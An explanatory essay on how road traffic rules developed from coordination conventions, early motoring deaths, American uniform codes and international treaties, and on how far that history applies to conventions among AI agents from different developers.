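# How road traffic rules developed through crashes and legislation, and how far the comparison holds for AI agents

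## Traffic rules as conventions, and the question they raise for AI agents

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass if both keep right or both keep left, but they collide if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Traffic rules solve this problem, and many like it, for people who have never met and have no time to talk. Motorists in the 1890s inherited a mix of local habits, and it took about seventy years of deaths, local experiments, lobbying and legislation before governments had a common international code.

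AI researchers have taken up the example because AI systems built by different companies now interact, often without having done so before. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong in such interactions, uses left-hand and right-hand driving as its simplest case of two habits that each work well but are incompatible.

### The driving-side game

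In *The Economics of Convention*, the economist Peyton Young (1996) imagines drivers who have to get out at every encounter and negotiate which side to take. Nobody does this, and game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose) provides a simple explanation. Each driver gets a payoff of 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 if they do not. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff, and the second is driver B's.

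| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A expects B to keep right. A then gets 1 by keeping right and 0 by keeping left, so A keeps right, and B reasons the same way about A. Game theorists call both keeping right a Nash equilibrium because neither party can do better by changing their choice alone. Both keeping left is another Nash equilibrium, with the same payoffs. This is a coordination game, a situation in which each party does best by matching the others' choice and more than one matching choice would work.

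The same arithmetic covers a whole country. Let *p* be the share of oncoming drivers who keep right. Keeping right then earns *p* on average and keeping left earns 1 − *p*, so right is the better choice when *p* is above one half and left when it is below. At exactly one half, the two choices are equally good, and half of all meetings go wrong either way. This is also an equilibrium, but a few extra drivers on either side are enough to upset it. The two stable outcomes are everyone on the left and everyone on the right.

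The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), built a general theory on cases like this one. In his first version, a regularity in people's behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his fuller version, which adds two conditions. There must be some alternative regularity that people would have wanted to follow if nearly everyone else had. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Young defines a convention more briefly as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". In plain words, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another pattern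 would have served as well.

Lewis allowed that one side might suit people slightly better than the other, perhaps because most of them are right-handed or because their cars have the steering wheel on the left. He also answered the objection that people keep right because the police will stop them if they don't. He wrote that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol". Suppose matching the other drivers is worth 1, failing to match them is worth 0, and driving on the left carries a fine worth 0.3. If everyone else drives on the left, a driver still gets 0.7 by keeping left, even with the fine, and 0 by keeping right. A lone driver would do better by switching only if the fine exceeded 1, the loss from a head-on collision.

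Philosophers have since attacked almost every clause of this definition, though *Convention for One* (2026), which proposes extending the idea to single individuals, still describes it as arguably the received view. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that a convention can survive when few people keep it, as with thank-you notes after a dinner party, because a convention concerns what people ought to do as well as what they do. On Lewis's account, by contrast, a speed limit that most drivers ignore is not a convention, even if it is law. The dispute hardly arises for the side of the road, since almost everyone complies, but it suggests that "traffic rules" is too broad a category to treat as one thing.

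### Right of way, speed and drink

At a crossroads, the drivers' interests differ slightly. The economist Robert Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, gives each of two approaching drivers a choice between slowing down and maintaining speed. If only one slows, both get through and the one who slowed loses a moment. If both slow, they still have to settle who goes first, which is worse for both than if only one had slowed. If neither slows, they crash. The following illustrative numbers fit his ranking.

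| | B slows | B maintains speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| **A maintains speed** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Again there are two stable outcomes, but now each driver prefers the one in which he goes first. A right-of-way rule selects one outcome by setting which road user goes first when paths cross, and the other has to wait. In *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams (2008) finds the same mixture of common and opposed interests where two lanes merge and where two drivers want to turn left across each other's path.

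The table shows the value of having some rule, almost any rule. Without one, the only equilibrium that treats both drivers alike is for each to maintain speed at random half the time. They then crash at one meeting in four and earn 1.5 each on average. If a traffic light gives each of them green half the time, they never crash and average 2.5 each, so long as both obey. Both will obey, because a driver who sees red knows that the other sees green. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports proposals to treat conventions in general as equilibria of this sort, with the traffic signal as an example.

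The signal doesn't need the force of law either. McAdams retells a thought experiment by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which the lights fail at a busy junction and a bystander steps into the road to direct traffic. He has no authority and cannot punish anyone, but drivers would probably follow his hand signals because each can see that the other has seen them. Sometimes drivers can coordinate without anyone directing them. *Spontaneous order*, a post on Jason Collins's blog, quotes a writer describing a bridge too narrow for two cars. When he first faced the problem, he guessed correctly that whoever was nearer would go first, borrowing the answer from "first come, first served".

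Speed limits and drink-driving laws work differently, because they restrain people who would gain by breaking them whatever everyone else does. The usual model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each driver gets 2 points when everyone keeps to the limit and 1 when nobody does, while a lone speeder gets 3 and the careful driver who meets him gets 0. Speeding then gains a driver one point whatever the other does, so everyone speeds and gets 1 instead of 2. Expecting others to keep to the limit doesn't give a driver a reason to do the same, since it means, if anything, a clearer road to speed on. The model fits drink-driving less well, because a sober driver coming the other way has no choice that would "match" the drunk driver's.

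McAdams observes that legal sanctions are often both necessary and sufficient in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, similarly distinguishes rules that people follow purely to coordinate, such as which side of the road to drive on, from rules that depend on disapproval and punishment, or on people's conscience when nobody is watching. Drink-driving laws clearly need some disapproval, punishment or conscience behind them. The categories overlap, since the exact number on a speed-limit sign is partly arbitrary, and a driver who runs a red light on an empty street is evading a restraint when there is nobody to coordinate with. But the differences between the categories affect what anyone can learn from an accident.

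A head-on collision between a driver who keeps left and one who keeps right proves that they failed to match, but it doesn't show which side is better. Even a thousand such collisions would only be a strong reason to have everyone keep to the same side. The choice of side has to depend on something else, such as what neighbouring countries do or which cars people already own.

Crashes at junctions are more informative. Drivers can read some priority rules more easily at speed than others, and investigators can compare the crashes under each rule. They cannot tell from the crashes who ought to wait, though. Crash statistics can support conclusions about how dangerous speeding and drink-driving are, but knowing this may change very little. The driver who enjoys the speed is often not the person who gets hurt, and somebody has to make the driver care about that person.

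### From a crash to a new rule

Accidents change behaviour through a feedback loop of harm, notice, diagnosis, new rule and adoption. For example, *Right Priority*, a teaching page from Living Economics, describes a Belgian rule under which a driver coming from the right had priority at a junction but lost it if he hesitated before entering.

The harm came about when a driver on the right slowed to look, and the driver on his left took this for hesitation and carried on. The first driver, thinking he had only been careful, pulled out, and the other car hit his left side.

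The loop continues only if someone besides those two notices more than one case. A single wreck looks like one driver's fault, but an insurer or police force that keeps seeing cars with the left side crushed has a pattern to explain.

Diagnosis is where the loop can most easily go wrong, I would guess most observers' first thought being careless driving.

An official who acted on that thought would raise the fines but leave the ambiguity in place. Living Economics blames the waiver rather than the priority-from-the-right rule itself, because the waiver depends on a judgement that two drivers make separately and in a hurry.

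Given that diagnosis, a legislature could abolish the waiver, or a town could put up stop signs where minor roads meet fast ones. Crashes at those junctions are especially frequent and serious, according to the page. Drivers would then have to learn the new rule and come to expect that other drivers have learned it too. A driver who relies on his new, unconditional priority is in more danger than before if the driver on his left still follows the old rule.

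### AI agents as strangers on the road

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. It may order goods, arrange a trip or drive a car. Hammond and colleagues admit that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear, but little here depends on exactly where it falls.

Miscoordination is failure between parties who want the same outcome but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues first define it strictly, for agents with identical preferences over outcomes. Two people seldom meet that standard, since even teammates care who scores, but a developer can give two AI agents the same goal. They then relax the definition to include agents whose interests largely overlap, such as two autonomous vehicles on one road, each of which would lose far more in a collision than it could gain by risky overtaking. They use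 "conflict" for failures between agents whose goals differ, where some other outcome would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. By these definitions, a mismatch over which side of the road to drive on is miscoordination, reckless speeding is closer to conflict, and confusion over right of way has elements of both.

One of Lewis's examples applies to software almost unchanged. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, they blocked each other's calls, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents soon settled on a convention that the original caller would ring back, which lasted for a decade or so, until the cut-offs ended. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent lose their connection halfway through an order. The buyer may get two deliveries if both agents resend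 the order, and will get none if both wait. Each agent's way of handling a lost connection might still have worked perfectly in its own developer's tests.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. When agents share a goal and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the others can act accordingly, since none has a reason to lie. This fails when agents must decide in a split second, when communication takes too many resources, or when the agents do not realise that there is anything to agree on. The survey illustrates this last danger with language models tuned to two countries' driving habits. Agents from different developers may also not have been trained together. And when several agents are learning at once, it can be hard to work out whose action caused a bad result, the same problem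 of diagnosis as in Belgium.

Oberlin's residents found their convention after only some irritating telephone calls. Motorists needed much more, including crashes and legislation, and people who predict that AI agents will develop conventions on their own usually have the motorists in mind. Developers now train a model, run many copies of it at once, and later replace it with another version. Can agents from different developers, deployed and updated in this way, acquire workable conventions through the same loop of harm, notice, diagnosis, new rule and adoption?

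One answer is yes, because road conventions improved with experience and those of AI agents will too. Another is that lobbies, experts and governments improved the road conventions, so AI agents will get good conventions only if comparable institutions supply them. The most pessimistic answer is that slow improvement was tolerable on the roads because of conditions that AI agents lack.

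## From the first motoring deaths to common traffic codes, 1896 to 1935

On 17 August 1896, a car giving demonstration rides at the Crystal Palace in south London hit and killed Bridget Driscoll, a 44-year-old labourer's wife who was walking through the grounds with her daughter and a friend. She was the first pedestrian in Britain to be killed by a petrol car. The country had little more than a handful of them at the time, according to the BBC's *How the UK's first fatal car accident unfolded* (2010).

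*London's First Motor Crashes* (M@, Londonist, 2015) sets out the two accounts that the inquest jury heard. Driscoll's daughter May said that the driver, Arthur Edsall, had steered erratically and shouted no warning. A passenger in the car said that Edsall had called "Stand back" and rung his bell, that two of the three women rushed to the left of the car, and that Driscoll hesitated over which way to turn. One witness compared the car's speed to that of a galloping horse. *Bridget was the first of 500,000 UK road deaths* (London News Online) reports that a technical expert testified that the car could not go faster than four and a half miles an hour.

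On either account, Edsall and Driscoll both wanted to avoid a collision, and neither could tell which way the other would go. English law had required carriages to keep left on public roads since 1835, but Edsall was a novice giving rides in a private park. He had been driving for three weeks, and nobody had told him which side of the road to keep to, as the insurer Allianz (2018) notes in its history of car insurance.

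After about six hours, the jury returned a verdict of accidental death, and the coroner said he hoped such a thing would never happen again. No prosecution followed, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history. The first two steps of the feedback loop had worked, since a death had occurred and a court had taken notice of it. But the diagnosis went no further than calling the death accidental, although Edsall's lack of instruction suggested an obvious remedy.

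The Locomotives on Highways Act received royal assent three days before Driscoll died, so her death did not prompt it. Earlier law limited cars on public roads to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, and required somebody to walk in front. The Act removed the requirement for a walker and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour, which the Local Government Board reduced to 12. The Motor Car Act of 1903 raised the limit to 20. It also required number plates and a driving licence, which cost five shillings and involved no test.

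Legislators could hardly have based these limits on a study of crashes, because there had been so few. The number plate probably helped people learn from later crashes more than the limits did, because a witness who noted it could tell the police which car had hit someone, even if the driver had not stopped.

Henry Bliss, a 69-year-old property dealer, became the first known American victim on 13 September 1899. According to the trade magazine Roads & Bridges, he got off a streetcar in New York and was turning to help a woman down when an electric taxi hit him. He died the next morning. The police charged the taxi driver with manslaughter, but a court acquitted him. The court could reach that verdict without deciding how drivers should pass a streetcar while people are getting off. American cities worked that out one by one, and a national model rule came only in 1926.

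### Eno's rules and the amber light

Some of New York's earliest traffic rules were a response to jams of horse-drawn traffic, not to deaths like these. William Phelps Eno, a businessman who had grown up in the city, drew up a plan in 1903 to clear the jams. It codified rules for driving, hand signals, signs, pavement markings, driver licensing and speed limits, according to Roads & Bridges, and he went on to design plans for London and Paris.

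Congestion was easier to learn from than deaths were, because a jam at a junction recurred every day in front of the policeman on duty. He could try a new arrangement in the morning and see by the afternoon whether it worked. City engineers had the same advantage with cars that swung out into the next lane when turning right. They increased the radius of the kerb at corners from 4 or 5 feet to between 12 and 15 feet, and drivers could then turn without swinging wide.

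London tried a traffic signal long before it had cars. In December 1868 the railway engineer John Peake Knight set one up outside the Houses of Parliament, with semaphore arms for the day and red and green gas lamps for the night. A policeman worked it by hand. Less than a month later, leaking gas exploded and badly injured the policeman on duty. Although the fault clearly lay in the gas supply, the city gave up the signal as well, and did not try traffic lights again until the 1920s.

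Electric lights removed that danger. In August 1914, Cleveland, Ohio, installed red and green lights at the corner of Euclid Avenue and East 105th Street, and a policeman switched them from a booth. The lights had a different weakness during the few seconds when they changed.

A car at 20 miles an hour covers about 29 feet a second. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes moderately, slowing by 10 feet per second each second, he needs about 72 feet to stop. If the light turns red when he is 50 feet from the junction, he will enter it while the cross traffic has green. Drivers therefore cannot count on the cross traffic having stopped during the first few seconds of their green light. Cleveland's signal sounded a buzzer before a change, but a driver some way back in a noisy street could easily miss it.

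In 1920 William Potts, a Detroit police officer, borrowed the amber light from railway signals and built a three-colour light that faced all four directions. In the example above, if the amber lasts two and a half seconds, drivers within 72 feet have time to reach the junction before red, and drivers further back should stop. Another second or two lets the last car cross. The amber also helped Potts with a second problem, because it covered the delay between officers who worked separate signals and could not all switch at the same instant.

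In this case, one police department handled every step. The officers who saw the near misses could work out the cause, change the equipment and make local drivers obey it, but they could not make the next city adopt the same light.

### Conflicting rules and uncounted crashes

Also in 1920, police towers on New York's Fifth Avenue showed white when traffic on the avenue could go and green when it had to stop for the cross streets. A visitor from Detroit who took green to mean "go", as it did at home, would have driven into the cross traffic.

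Speed limits, hand signals and priority at junctions also differed from place to place. Herbert Hoover, then US Secretary of Commerce, told the first National Conference on Street and Highway Safety in 1924 that if he drove between Washington and New York carefully obeying either city's regulations, he could be convicted on a dozen counts. Each set of rules might work well among drivers who had learned it. Horse traffic had seldom left the area where its rules applied, but a car could cross several such areas in an afternoon.

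Nobody knew how many crashes this confusion caused, because few officials counted crashes properly. Twenty states required no crash data, according to Roads & Bridges. The conference put the toll for 1923 at 22,600 deaths and 678,000 serious injuries, but its statisticians had estimated the injuries by multiplying the deaths by 30. For 1924 they multiplied by 25 and arrived at 582,275, according to a footnote in the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Statistics*. The new multiplier lowered the injury estimate by almost 100,000, although deaths rose by 3 per cent.

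Even the reported number of deaths depended on which deaths officials counted. In the table below, the narrow count leaves out cars' collisions with heavier vehicles, such as trains and streetcars. Robert Lamont, by then Secretary of Commerce, gave the wider count to the third conference in 1930.

| Year | Deaths, narrow count | Per 100,000 cars | Deaths, wider count | Per 100,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
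| 1917 | 9,097 | 182 | | |
| 1920 | 11,074 | 119 | 12,500 | 136 |
| 1924 | 17,566 | 100 | | |
| 1925 | | | 22,000 | 110 |
| 1929 | | | 31,000 | 117 |

Motor vehicles killed 36 Americans in 1900. By 1931 road deaths had reached 33,500. Deaths per 100,000 registered cars fell until the mid-1920s, reaching a low of 107 in 1926 on the wider count, and then rose. The conference's statisticians could not say whether people were driving further, faster or more recklessly.

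Better crash records first required a standard form. In *Highway Accident Statistics*, a talk to highway researchers in about 1927, Sidney Williams said that only a handful of states had a satisfactory reporting system. His organisation, the National Safety Council, had designed a standard report on a four-by-six-inch card. The officer ticked boxes for what the driver and the pedestrian were doing, the weather, the light, and the condition of the road and the vehicle. Large departments transferred the answers to punch cards and sorted them by machine. If clerks filed the original reports by street, an engineer could pull out those for every crash at one corner and look for what the crashes had in common.

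The council's committee decided, unanimously as Williams remembered it, not to sort crashes by fault, because impartial people often disagreed about fault and many crashes had several causes. It was easier to record that a driver had been cutting in on a wet road at dusk. If "did not have right of way" turned up on thousands of cards, lawmakers could draw their own conclusions. The Driscoll and Bliss cases had ended with a decision about one driver, and the committee was trying to keep its diagnosis of crashes from ending the same way.

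In under three years, New York, North Carolina and 59 cities elsewhere had adopted the form. By 1930 the states and cities using it had a combined population of 68 million, more than half the country's total.

### Hoover's first two conferences

The country had also been slow to notice the total number of road deaths. President Calvin Coolidge told the 1924 delegates that people would shudder if a year's deaths came in one calamity. "The loss is no less disastrous because diffused in time and space," he said. A town that lost three people in a year saw three separate tragedies, each with its own driver to blame. Hoover recalled that two or three years earlier newspapers had very rarely put a street accident on the front page. Now, he said, more than two hundred papers were working with national associations to analyze local accidents daily.

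Hoover had called the National Conference at the request of many interested groups, and set up eight committees six months in advance so that delegates could start with remedies instead of speeches. The delegates included police and highway officials, insurers, railway and streetcar companies, carmakers, motoring clubs, safety councils, labour unions, chambers of commerce and women's clubs. Eno was also a member, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Herbert Hoover (1929-1933)*.

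Hoover saw no conflict of interest between these groups. He said that at least 65 per cent of the people using the streets at any moment were on foot, but none of the nine associations that helped organise and pay for the conference existed to represent pedestrians. This imbalance matters to historians who trace rules such as those against jaywalking to the motor lobby.

The delegates agreed that the rules of the road, signs, signals and road markings should be identical everywhere, but that states could differ more on matters such as parking. They did not want Congress to impose any of this. Coolidge said that uniformity should come from the states' common desire to protect people, and that the federal government's job was to collect the best experience and pass it on. A federal law might have produced uniform rules sooner, but leaving the matter to 48 legislatures allowed states to try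 different laws and compare the results.

In 1924 Hoover was much surer about the causes of crashes than he had reason to be. He called most accidents proof in themselves of incompetence, carelessness or recklessness, and wanted punishment that drivers would remember for the rest of their lives. When he opened the second National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1926) fifteen months later, a new committee on causes had reported, as its main finding, that very little was known about what caused any particular crash. Hoover told the delegates that they were setting out to stop accidents without knowing the fundamental cause of those that did not come from sheer recklessness.

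He still wanted drastic enforcement, and the conference went ahead with new rules. It had some justification for not waiting, because a country can gain from having everyone drive on the same side of the road without knowing which side is safer, as the driving-side game shows.

Other rules did depend on a correct diagnosis, which could be hard to make. Roads & Bridges recounts that the 1924 committee on traffic control blamed collisions on the wrong side of the road partly on the road's shape, though careless driving was the obvious explanation. Builders in the days of horses had raised the middle of the road into a high crown, and motorists stayed near the top of it, dangerously close to oncoming cars. Fining drivers would not have changed the road's shape. Painted centre lines also helped, and research in the 1940s confirmed that they kept cars in position. One story credits them to June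 McCarroll, a California doctor who thought of the idea in 1917 after a truck ran her off the road. The local chamber of commerce and the county board turned her down, so she painted a line herself and campaigned through the state's women's clubs until the idea won acceptance.

### Drafting the Uniform Vehicle Code

Between the two conferences, Hoover appointed a committee to write model laws that states could adopt. Nathan William MacChesney, a lawyer who had led the national body that drafts uniform state laws, chaired it. J. Allen Davis, a lawyer for the Automobile Club of Southern California, was the draftsman. The members included two police chiefs, state officials, insurers, a truck maker, a taxi company, an official of the locomotive engineers' union and a professor of experimental psychology.

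According to the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (1926), the drafters considered the states' existing motor laws, the principles agreed in 1924 and a draft by the uniform-law commissioners, and tried to include the best provisions of each. They had to rely mostly on judgement to decide which were best, because hardly any state had records good enough to show what effect a particular clause had had. But the states' laws had at least been in use, and police and officials knew which ones caused problems.

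The draft required drivers to keep right and set rules for overtaking, turning, signalling and priority at junctions. It presumed speeds lawful up to 15 miles an hour in congested districts, 20 in residential ones and 35 in open country, if conditions allowed. A driver who went faster was presumed to be breaking the law and had to justify the speed.

It also put the missing early steps of the loop into law. A driver had to stop after a crash, give his name and registration number, help the injured, and report a serious accident within 24 hours. Garage keepers also had to report damaged cars within 24 hours, which would catch some of the drivers who had not stopped. A state motor vehicle department would then collect, analyse and publish the accident figures.

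Nearly 1,000 delegates, including official delegations from 43 states, met in March 1926 and endorsed the Uniform Vehicle Code with some changes. The uniform-law commissioners and the American Bar Association later approved it. The committee had drafted three acts, and the drafters later moved the provisions on car theft and title into a fourth. By the early 1930s, the four acts had made very different progress.

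| Act | What it did | Progress by about 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Registration | Set up a state department, registered vehicles and collected accident reports | Every state registered cars, but many laws lacked parts of the model |
| II. Anti-theft | Gave each car a certificate of title and shared lists of stolen cars | Half the states had title laws |
| III. Licensing | Examined new drivers and allowed the state to withdraw licences | 21 states and Washington, DC, examined all new drivers, up from 10 states in 1926 |
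| IV. Traffic | Set the rules of the road | States had moved furthest towards uniformity here |

*Uniform Traffic Laws*, a pamphlet for state officials from the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, dated about 1932, gives the fullest case for having the same rules everywhere. Under uniform rules, motorists would understand the law more easily and break it by accident less often. More importantly, each driver could anticipate what others would do, especially when they signalled a turn, overtook, or met at a junction.

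Suppose one state gives priority to the car on the right, and its neighbour gives it to the car on the bigger road. Near the border, a driver on the bigger road meets a visitor coming from his right. Each thinks he has priority and keeps his speed, which is the only combination in Sugden's crossroads game that ends in a crash. A common code using either rule would prevent the crash without either driver needing to know where the other came from. Without a common code, a driver who knew this could still avoid the crash, but he cannot find it out in the two seconds available.

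This reasoning is sound, but the National Conference could not say how many lives uniformity would save. It claimed that uniform rules "greatly lessened" the danger of accidents without a count of crashes between drivers who followed different laws. In 1924, Hoover had called confusion over the regulations a considerable cause of accidents, after incompetence, carelessness and recklessness.

Uniformity helped against car thieves for a different reason. In the first ten months of 1931, Pennsylvanians reported 3,757 stolen cars and recovered 2,791. Thieves had taken many of the others to states without title laws, where a false bill of sale was probably enough to sell a car. Anyone could exploit this gap in the law, and Pennsylvania could not close it by improving its own records.

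### How the states took it up

Pennsylvania based its 1927 vehicle code on the model and later amended it for local conditions. Minnesota adopted parts of the traffic act that year, and Delaware adopted the Code in 1929. Utah followed with its own uniform traffic act in 1931, as the Utah Highway Patrol's *Uniform Act Regulating Traffic on Highway* records.

Driver licensing met the most resistance. Some people in the motor trade feared that an examination would put buyers off, and taxpayers objected to another fee. Rural families complained that a minimum age of 16 would stop children driving to school, so the conference offered junior licences for daytime use in a limited area. The test was not very severe. About a quarter of applicants failed at the first attempt, half of them because they did not know the traffic laws, but only about 3 per cent never passed.

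The evidence for licensing is weaker than it first appears. Between 1920 and 1931, registered cars in the north-eastern licensing states increased by 222 per cent and deaths by 128.5 per cent, so deaths per car fell by about 29 per cent. In six southern states without licensing, cars increased by 229 per cent and deaths by 403 per cent, so deaths per car rose by about 53 per cent. The National Conference called the case for licensing overwhelming.

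But the north-east was also more urban, and Williams had reported that death rates were rising faster in rural areas than in cities as new highways opened. The states that examined drivers also tended to have stronger motor departments and better enforcement. The figures are reasonable evidence for combining these measures, but they cannot show how much of the difference came from the examination.

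The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Ways and Means to Traffic Safety* (1930) reports on the third conference, which Hoover opened as President and Lamont chaired. About 23 states had by then adopted at least one of the Code's acts or brought their laws closer to it. A committee had reviewed the text in light of those states' experience, and the delegates made further changes before recommending the revised version to every state.

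They also had better accident records than in 1924, from which they firmly concluded that violations of right of way and driving on the wrong side were among the main causes of crashes between vehicles, and that states should enact and enforce clear rules on both. This was a reasonable use of the records, although a tick beside "wrong side" on an accident card did not show whether the driver, the road's camber or a missing line was to blame.

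The delegates' reasoning about pedestrians was weaker. Many pedestrians died crossing at junctions without signals, and the delegates took this as proof that pedestrians should have right of way there. Many others died crossing between junctions, which the delegates took as proof that states should forbid the practice. In both cases a car had hit someone crossing the road, but the delegates made the driver give way in the first and the pedestrian in the second. The number of deaths could not justify either rule without a view about what streets were for.

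Deaths continued to climb as states adopted the Code. In 1931, there were 33,500 deaths and 25.8 million registered vehicles, or about 130 deaths per 100,000 vehicles, well above the 1926 low. Hoover argued in 1930 that traffic was growing faster than the safety work, and that the roads would have been much worse without that work. He may have been right, since deaths per car don't account for how far each car travels, and nobody could observe what would have happened in the same states without the new laws. Still, given the rise in deaths, the spread of the Code does not by itself prove that the loop was already saving lives.

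Britain also adopted a common code at this time, though Parliament could impose it on the whole country at once. More than 7,000 people a year were dying on British roads. The Road Traffic Act of 1930 abolished the 20 mile-an-hour limit for cars, which drivers widely ignored, and required the transport minister to issue guidance for all road users. The first Highway Code went on sale in April 1931 for a penny. Breaking a rule in the code was not in itself an offence, but a court could consider the breach when deciding whether someone had driven dangerously. The government had in effect listed what road users should expect of one another and left most of the enforcement to them.

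In America, the National Conference soon counted 34 states that had adopted the Code in whole or substantial part, or had revised their laws in line with it. The proceedings of the fourth National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1934) repeat the figure but leave out the mention of revised laws, so all 34 states appear to have adopted the Code itself. The earlier description is probably more accurate, since Daniel Roper, the new Secretary of Commerce, told the same 1934 meeting that he had driven through states that each had a different system of signals and regulations.

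The fourth conference drew on much wider experience when it revised the Code again. Its staff tabulated every state's motor laws and asked police, engineers, officials and motoring clubs what they would change. The committee then circulated a draft and held an open meeting to hear criticism. The new version had simpler speed rules that police could enforce more easily, headlight requirements that reflected newer technology, regular vehicle inspections, and better protection for school buses. It also combined the registration and anti-theft acts and added new acts on civil liability and on drivers' financial responsibility for the harm they caused.

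John Harriss presented the final text. He was the former deputy police commissioner who had put up the Fifth Avenue towers, on which a green light meant stop.

### One manual for signs

In the early 1930s, road signs could still change at the edge of town. The American Association of State Highway Officials had published a manual for rural highway signs in 1927, and the National Conference had a separate manual for city streets, which the American Engineering Council drew up between 1927 and 1930. Both were meant to make signs uniform, but highway departments and cities could each follow their own manual and still use different signs.

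In 1932 the two bodies formed a joint committee under E. W. James of the federal Bureau of Public Roads. The work took nearly two years, partly because the committee needed experiments on how well different signs and signals worked. As with the Code, it circulated a draft, heard objections at an open meeting and made changes. The National Conference approved the result in May 1934, and it was published in 1935 as the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways*.

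Detroit put up the first stop sign in 1915, with black letters on white. In the 1920s highway officials chose a yellow background and an octagonal shape, which drivers could recognise even from behind. The Bureau of Public Roads began to study the visibility of sign colours in 1933, but stop signs stayed black on yellow until 1955, when officials changed them to white on red because research showed that drivers noticed red more readily.

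## International treaties and the difficulty of changing an established rule

Cars crossed national borders as well as state lines. A motorist could drive from Paris to Brussels in a day, but a Belgian policeman did not have to accept his French licence. European governments made their first treaty about cars in Paris in 1909, fifteen years before Hoover's first conference. The early treaties dealt mostly with papers, vehicles and signs, and later ones added more and more rules about driving.

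| Treaty | What it made common | What it left to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1909 | Basic vehicle requirements, travel papers and four danger signs | The rules of the road |
| Paris, 1926 (two treaties) | An international driving permit and triangular danger signs | The side of the road and most driving rules |
| Geneva, 1931 | Three classes of sign that drivers could tell apart by shape | Everything except signs |
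| Geneva, 1949 | Basic driving rules, with one side of the road for each whole country | Which side that was |
| Vienna, 1968 | A much fuller set of driving rules, and a separate treaty on signs | Which side to drive on, and many details through formal exceptions |

Under the 1909 treaty, a visitor who met or overtook another vehicle had to follow local custom. A French driver in a country that drove on the left therefore had to keep left. Each country could keep its own rule and apply it to everyone on its roads. Only visitors had to adjust, which caused little trouble while foreign cars were rare.

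The 1949 treaty came into force in 1952 and now has 102 parties, including the United States. It had a separate protocol on road signs, which the United States did not join.

### The Vienna Convention

The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic*, the official record of the 1968 treaty, traces the treaty conference to two resolutions that the UN's Economic and Social Council passed in July 1966 and May 1967. Delegates met in Vienna from 7 October to 8 November 1968 and produced two treaties, the Vienna Convention on road traffic and another on signs and signals. Most of the 36 governments that signed the Vienna Convention did so on the last day.

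States that join the treaty must make their own rules of the road "conform in substance" to its rules. Traffic must keep to the same side on practically all roads in a country. Drivers must signal before turning, suit their speed to the conditions and normally overtake on the side nearer the middle of the road. At a junction without signs, a driver in a country that keeps right gives way to vehicles coming from the right, but countries that keep left can choose their own rule. The delegates could let each country choose its side, even though this is the purest coordination problem on the road, because drivers only need to agree with others in the same country.

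Every moving vehicle must also have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. In 1968 this needed little discussion.

A state can join a treaty but opt out of particular rules by entering a reservation. Germany reserved the right to have no speed limit on some kinds of road. Brazil insisted that people who had learned to drive on the left take a road test before driving there. Finland wanted drivers coming off a track to give way to everyone on the road, including pedestrians, because the treaty mentioned only vehicles.

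The Nordic countries disagreed with other countries about how to join a motorway. A 1993 amendment required joining drivers to give way to traffic already there. Denmark, Norway and Sweden rejected it, and Finland entered a reservation. Norway preferred the "zip-fastener" principle, in which cars from the two lanes take turns. Either rule works if everyone knows it, but a Norwegian on a German motorway who expects to take turns may pull out in front of a driver who expects him to wait. The American states had the same problem with priority at junctions.

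About twenty governments also refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes over the treaty. Their refusal matters less than it would for a treaty on arms or fishing, because a country that has chosen one side of the road gains nothing by secretly driving on the other.

The treaty was to take effect one year after its fifteenth ratification. San Marino ratified first, in July 1970. Iran became the fifteenth on 21 May 1976, and the treaty came into force on 21 May 1977, almost nine years after the conference. France had joined by then, but many of Europe's other large motoring countries had not. West Germany ratified in 1978, Italy in 1996 and Britain in 2018. Ten signatories, including Spain, Mexico and South Korea, have never ratified it.

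These dates overstate how long driving practices took to converge. When Britain joined, it declared that it already complied with many of the rules through the Highway Code, which dates from 1931. Spain is still outside the treaty, but Spaniards drive much as the French do. Neighbours often copied one another's rules without waiting for a treaty, so the number of ratifications is a poor measure of how many drivers shared a rule.

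The treaty now has 91 parties, but the United States and the People's Republic of China are not among them. The United States still belongs to the 1949 treaty. It probably stayed out of the Vienna Convention partly because its traffic laws come from the states, and joining would have meant bringing fifty sets of laws into line with a text that the state legislatures had not written. It also had less to gain from joining, because the Uniform Vehicle Code had already made state laws much more alike.

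### Two families of road signs

The companion treaty, the Convention on Road Signs and Signals, came into force in June 1978. European governments had been developing common signs since 1909 and relied on shapes and pictures, which drivers could follow without reading the local language. American signs, developed among drivers who mostly read English, used more words. By 1968 each system had millions of signs on the roads and millions of drivers who knew them.

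The delegates let states choose between alternative designs for some signs. A danger sign could be a triangle with a red border or an American-style yellow diamond. A stop sign could be a red octagon or a circle with a red triangle inside. Each country had to use one version throughout its territory. The treaties had settled which side of the road to drive on in the same way.

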